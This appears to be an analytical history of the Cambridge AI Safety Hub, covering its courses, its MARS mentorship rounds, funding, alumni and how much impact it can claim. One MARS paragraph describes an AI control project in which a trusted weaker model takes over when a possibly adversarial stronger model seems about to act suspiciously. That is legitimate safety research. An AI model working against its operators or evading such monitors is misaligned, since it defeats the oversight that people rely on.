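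This arrangement let specialists teach their own subjects and let CAISH find out early who would do the work. But participants who picked different sessions would not have spent six weeks arguing with the same few people, which was much of what participants in the 2021 online course had liked.

It is unclear whether the Fast-Track replaced the reading groups. In an undated students' union listing, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) names the Fast-Track alongside other "educational courses and workshops". A July advertisement for a programme manager (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025) included designing "workshops, fellowship, and lectures" among the duties, so the organisers still had some kind of fellowship in mind. CAISH also helped to arrange lectures in the university's engineering department. *Edward Young*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes a series in which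 Young, a doctoral student, covered how language models work, how developers try to make them safer and where those methods fail.

### MARS

CAISH's main research programme was MARS, originally short for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students, in which small teams worked on a project under an experienced researcher. The first round was probably under way by the first half of 2024, though CAISH does not appear to have published an announcement of it. In the acknowledgements to *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and seven co-authors thank MARS for bringing some of them together and paying for computing and in-person research sprints.

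For their paper, the team trained small neural networks to pick the largest of several numbers, then tried to prove how often the networks would be right. Checking every input gives an exact answer, but four numbers with 64 possible values each make nearly 17 million inputs. Someone who understands how the network finds the largest number can write a much shorter proof, usually with a weaker guarantee. The team devised 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. Small errors with no pattern accumulated, which was a major obstacle. MATS, another research training programme, reproduces the findings on its website.

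Later rounds are easier to date, although the dates below come from advertisements and may have changed.

| Round | Planned dates | In-person week |
|---|---|---|
| MARS 2.0 | 13 January to 15 April 2025 | Cambridge |
| MARS 3.0 | 7 July to late September 2025 | Cambridge |
| MARS 4.0 | 1 December 2025 to early or mid-February 2026 | Cambridge |
| MARS V | July to September or October 2026 | Oxford or Cambridge |

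According to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0*, teams started their projects during an intensive week of workshops and talks, with free meals and accommodation, then worked remotely and met their mentor weekly. Participants were volunteers, and CAISH asked them for about eight hours a week, or 15 or more for some projects. Eight hours a week for twelve weeks is nearly 100 hours, several times the commitment of the Fast-Track. People could fit this around a degree or a job, but it favoured those who could afford to work unpaid. Mentors in the third round could claim $30 an hour.

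When recruiting those mentors, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub compared MARS to SPAR, a similar part-time programme without the in-person week. It reported that past mentors and participants had mostly liked the week and thought it gave projects momentum. It also listed earlier participants' publications at NeurIPS, ICML and EMNLP, all major machine learning or language technology conferences, but did not say how many projects had ended without a publication.

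Applicants to MARS first filled in a general form, and some then took a coding test or wrote an assignment. Those who passed applied to individual mentors, who made the final choice. By the fourth round, each mentor application could take up to two hours, according to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*. The technical track had required strong programming and some machine learning since at least the second round, so someone who had only finished a reading group would often have needed more training first.

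For the fifth round, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) promised more than 20 projects. It seems not to have published totals for earlier rounds, so the rate of growth is unknown. One of the new projects, with James Lucassen of Redwood Research, concerned AI control, the study of how to use a capable model safely even if it might be working against its operators. The team was to test a method in which a weaker but trusted model takes over when the stronger one seems about to do something suspicious. This lowers performance. For example, if the strong model completes 80% of its tasks and the trusted one 40%, handing over a quarter of the tasks regardless of difficulty reduces the success rate to 70%. A good protocol therefore has to catch dangerous actions without handing over too much ordinary work.

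Another project, with Shivam Raval and Luiza Corpaci, dealt with Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The check covers whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what the person intended. For example, if someone wants to prove that every number in a list is positive and an AI model translates this as "some number in the list is positive", a valid proof of the translation would not establish the original claim. The team planned to detect such mistranslations and look inside the model for their cause.

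By 2026 CAISH was recruiting well beyond Cambridge. Dollman (2026), in *Summer research fellowship for computer science students*, wrote as a co-director to students at the University of Florida. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026) made a similar offer to students at Purdue University in Indiana, with flights, visas and lodging paid. It gave Cambridge as the location of the in-person week, while the invitation to Oxford's mathematicians gave Oxford. Both may be right, since Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026), an automated events listing, lists two possible weeks in July. A successful MARS project is weak evidence about the reading groups, because its members may never have attended one or studied at Cambridge.

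### Staff and money

CAISH had two full-time staff in early 2025 and was looking for a third. *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*, its job advert, listed an estimated salary of £45,000 to £56,000 a year. Harrison explained in a post about the same job that the legal employer was Meridian Impact, a community interest company whose team also gave CAISH operational support.

Two organisers paid within the advertised range would have used £90,000 to £112,000 a year of Open Philanthropy's £164,884 operating grant, leaving roughly £53,000 to £75,000 for employment costs, retreats, travel and everything else. Open Philanthropy's page shows no later increase to the grant. The grant may have covered a different year than the advertised salaries, with different staff.

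### Where people went

CAISH tells applicants on its membership page that they can meet past members who work at the UK AI Safety Institute, DeepMind, GovAI, Apollo Research, CHAI (a research centre at Berkeley), Redwood Research and MATS. The page includes no names, numbers or dates. The claim would be true if only one person had gone to each organisation, and someone "at" MATS might be a trainee rather than an employee. The Fast-Track advertisement adds Anthropic to the list as a workplace of "alumni", but does not specify what they were alumni of.

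Members were also a different group from people who had taken a fellowship. In its mission statement, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub counted full-time Cambridge researchers as members, some of whom may have been well into their careers when they joined. A member who moved from a Cambridge laboratory to DeepMind would fit the description even if they had learned nothing in a reading group.

A few people mention CAISH in their own biographies, which give more detail about how it fitted into their careers. Zach Liu, a Cambridge engineering student from Singapore, ran CAISH's student committee for a couple of years and took part in MARS and in ARENA, a technical training programme. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists Liu as a fellow of ERA, a separate research programme, with a project on training AI systems to behave morally over long tasks. Liu had also worked on machine learning at Amazon Prime Video.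 Judging by this biography, CAISH was a large part of Liu's route into the field, but more as a place to organise and do research than as a course.

Chris Leong attended CaMLAB, CAISH's programming bootcamp, and became an ERA fellow in 2025 with a project on AI advisers that help people make wise decisions. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* describes Leong as a long-time member of the AI safety community who had helped build it in Australia and facilitated courses for BlueDot. Leong had also attended ARENA and a summer school on cooperative AI. The bootcamp may have taught Leong a good deal of programming, but it is unlikely to explain why Leong works on AI safety.

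The closest match to a fellowship participant is Israel Mason-Williams, who lists a period as "AI Safety Fellow, Cambridge AI Safety Hub" in *Israel Mason-Williams*, a profile for a doctoral training programme. According to a personal website, Mason-Williams began a Cambridge master's degree in computer science in October 2023 and a doctorate in safe and trusted AI in October 2024. The fellowship probably fell in CAISH's second year, though neither page identifies it. Mason-Williams had a first-class computer science degree and a research job in bioinformatics before coming to Cambridge, and presented work on compressing neural networks at a leading conference in May 2024.

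Zhonghao He may have taken part in CAISH's first year. He (2024) reports joining Cambridge AI Safety Labs as a researcher in December 2022 and contributing to a paper on the harms of AI systems that act with growing independence. The Labs have the same name as the student research programme that Open Philanthropy funded through Cambridge Effective Altruism, and He joined three months after CAISH began. Both facts make it somewhat more likely that the Labs were CAISH's supervised projects under another name, but He does not mention CAISH. Before joining the Labs, He had held a research fellowship at Stanford on AI governance and helped organise a programme on AI safety in China.

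None of the four biographies mentions the introductory reading group or the policy fellowship by name, so these careers cannot be used to show that the groups had an effect. The omission is not evidence that they had none, because people tend to leave a six-week discussion group off a short biography once they have more impressive experience to list. The biographies also cover only people who stayed in the field, since someone who attended a reading group and then went into unrelated work has little reason to mention it.

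### The nearest measurement

The best figures on what students of this material went on to do come from the 2022 worldwide online course, which accepted 342 of its 450 applicants. BlueDot compared what these 342 people were doing when they were accepted with what they were doing about two years later.

From CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application answers about experience and career plans, the team judged that 18 of the 342 people (5%) were already working on AI safety at the start. It later searched for each person online and sent a survey in January 2024. It counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105. BlueDot gives this as 37% of the total, though 123 out of 342 is closer to 36%.

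Counting everyone who received an offer was sensible because it stopped the team from leaving out those who lost interest. But BlueDot was assessing its own course and had to judge from public profiles whose work was "AI safety-motivated". It did not publish the number of survey replies. People with an active online presence would also have been easier to find and classify.

These rates cannot be applied to CAISH. The online course drew applicants from around the world, many of whom could change jobs at once, whereas a first-year Cambridge undergraduate might still have been studying two years later. BlueDot accepted 76% of applicants, while CAISH's acceptance rates for its reading groups are unknown. The teaching and the job market when people finished also differed. CAISH has not published how many people took part, so a percentage could not be converted into a number of participants.

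### Who gets the credit

BlueDot's count also doesn't show how much of the increase the course caused. Of the 105 people who moved into AI safety, 85 had wanted to when they applied and had at least tentative plans, while the other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot thought that most of those 20 would have been doing something else without the course, and that the course had helped the other 85 find good jobs sooner or do them better.

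At £440 for each of 342 people, the course cost about £150,000. That is around £1,430 for each new person in the field if all 105 are counted, or about £7,500 if only the 20 are. Even the higher figure would be cheap for a change of career, but it depends on BlueDot's judgement of what people would otherwise have done, and some of the 20 might have become interested anyway. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made the subject famous. A year later the British government set up its AI Safety Institute, so there were new jobs for people who had never taken a course.

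Leaving out the 85 altogether would understate the course's effect. If it brought each of them into the field three months earlier, it added more than 21 years of work in total. BlueDot did not estimate how much sooner they entered the field, and the total is right only if jobs were available to them earlier. Where an alumnus took a post that another good candidate would have filled, the gain was only the difference between the two candidates.

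As with the January 2023 camp, the rejected applicants would make a rough comparison group. Searching for the 108 who got no offer would at least show how many entered the field without the course. Comparing Fast-Track participants who passed the introductory stage with those who did not would be misleading, because people who finish their assignments are likely to do better afterwards regardless of what they are taught.

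Overlapping programmes make it harder still to credit results to any one of them. The Alignment Research Center funded *Compact Proofs*, and the authors thank it for making the project "possible at all". MARS introduced some of the authors to each other and paid for computing and sprints. Two research centres in Berkeley hosted some of them. MATS, where Thomas Kwa had been a trainee, lists the paper among its own results. All of these organisations can truthfully mention the paper to a donor, but adding up their lists would count it several times. Liu and Leong, who had each been through at least three programmes, would also be counted several times. A better test is what would have happened without a given organisation. For MARS and this paper, that depends on whether the authors would have met anyway, which only they could guess at.

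CAISH's organisers have a reasonable case for doing the work despite this uncertainty. They think that AI could do enormous harm and that very few people are trying to prevent it, so even a few extra researchers would be worth a lot. The operating grant was equal to about three years of one organiser's salary at the top of the advertised range. If it led two capable people to spend two years each on research they would not otherwise have done, it produced more research time than hiring one researcher at that salary would have. That is a low bar, although someone would still have to pay the recruits. CAISH has published nothing that shows whether it met this bar. In its 2025 job form, it claims to have built "one of the UK's most active AI safety talent pipelines", which describes activity rather than results.

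Harrison went further, arguing that people who run such programmes often shape the field more than an individual researcher does, for example by choosing which researchers to promote as mentors. Harrison was trying to recruit a colleague at the time, but the example is good. In a programme with more than 20 projects, the choice of mentors determines what a large group of newcomers will work on for months. The example applies much better to MARS than to the first reading groups, which used someone else's curriculum.
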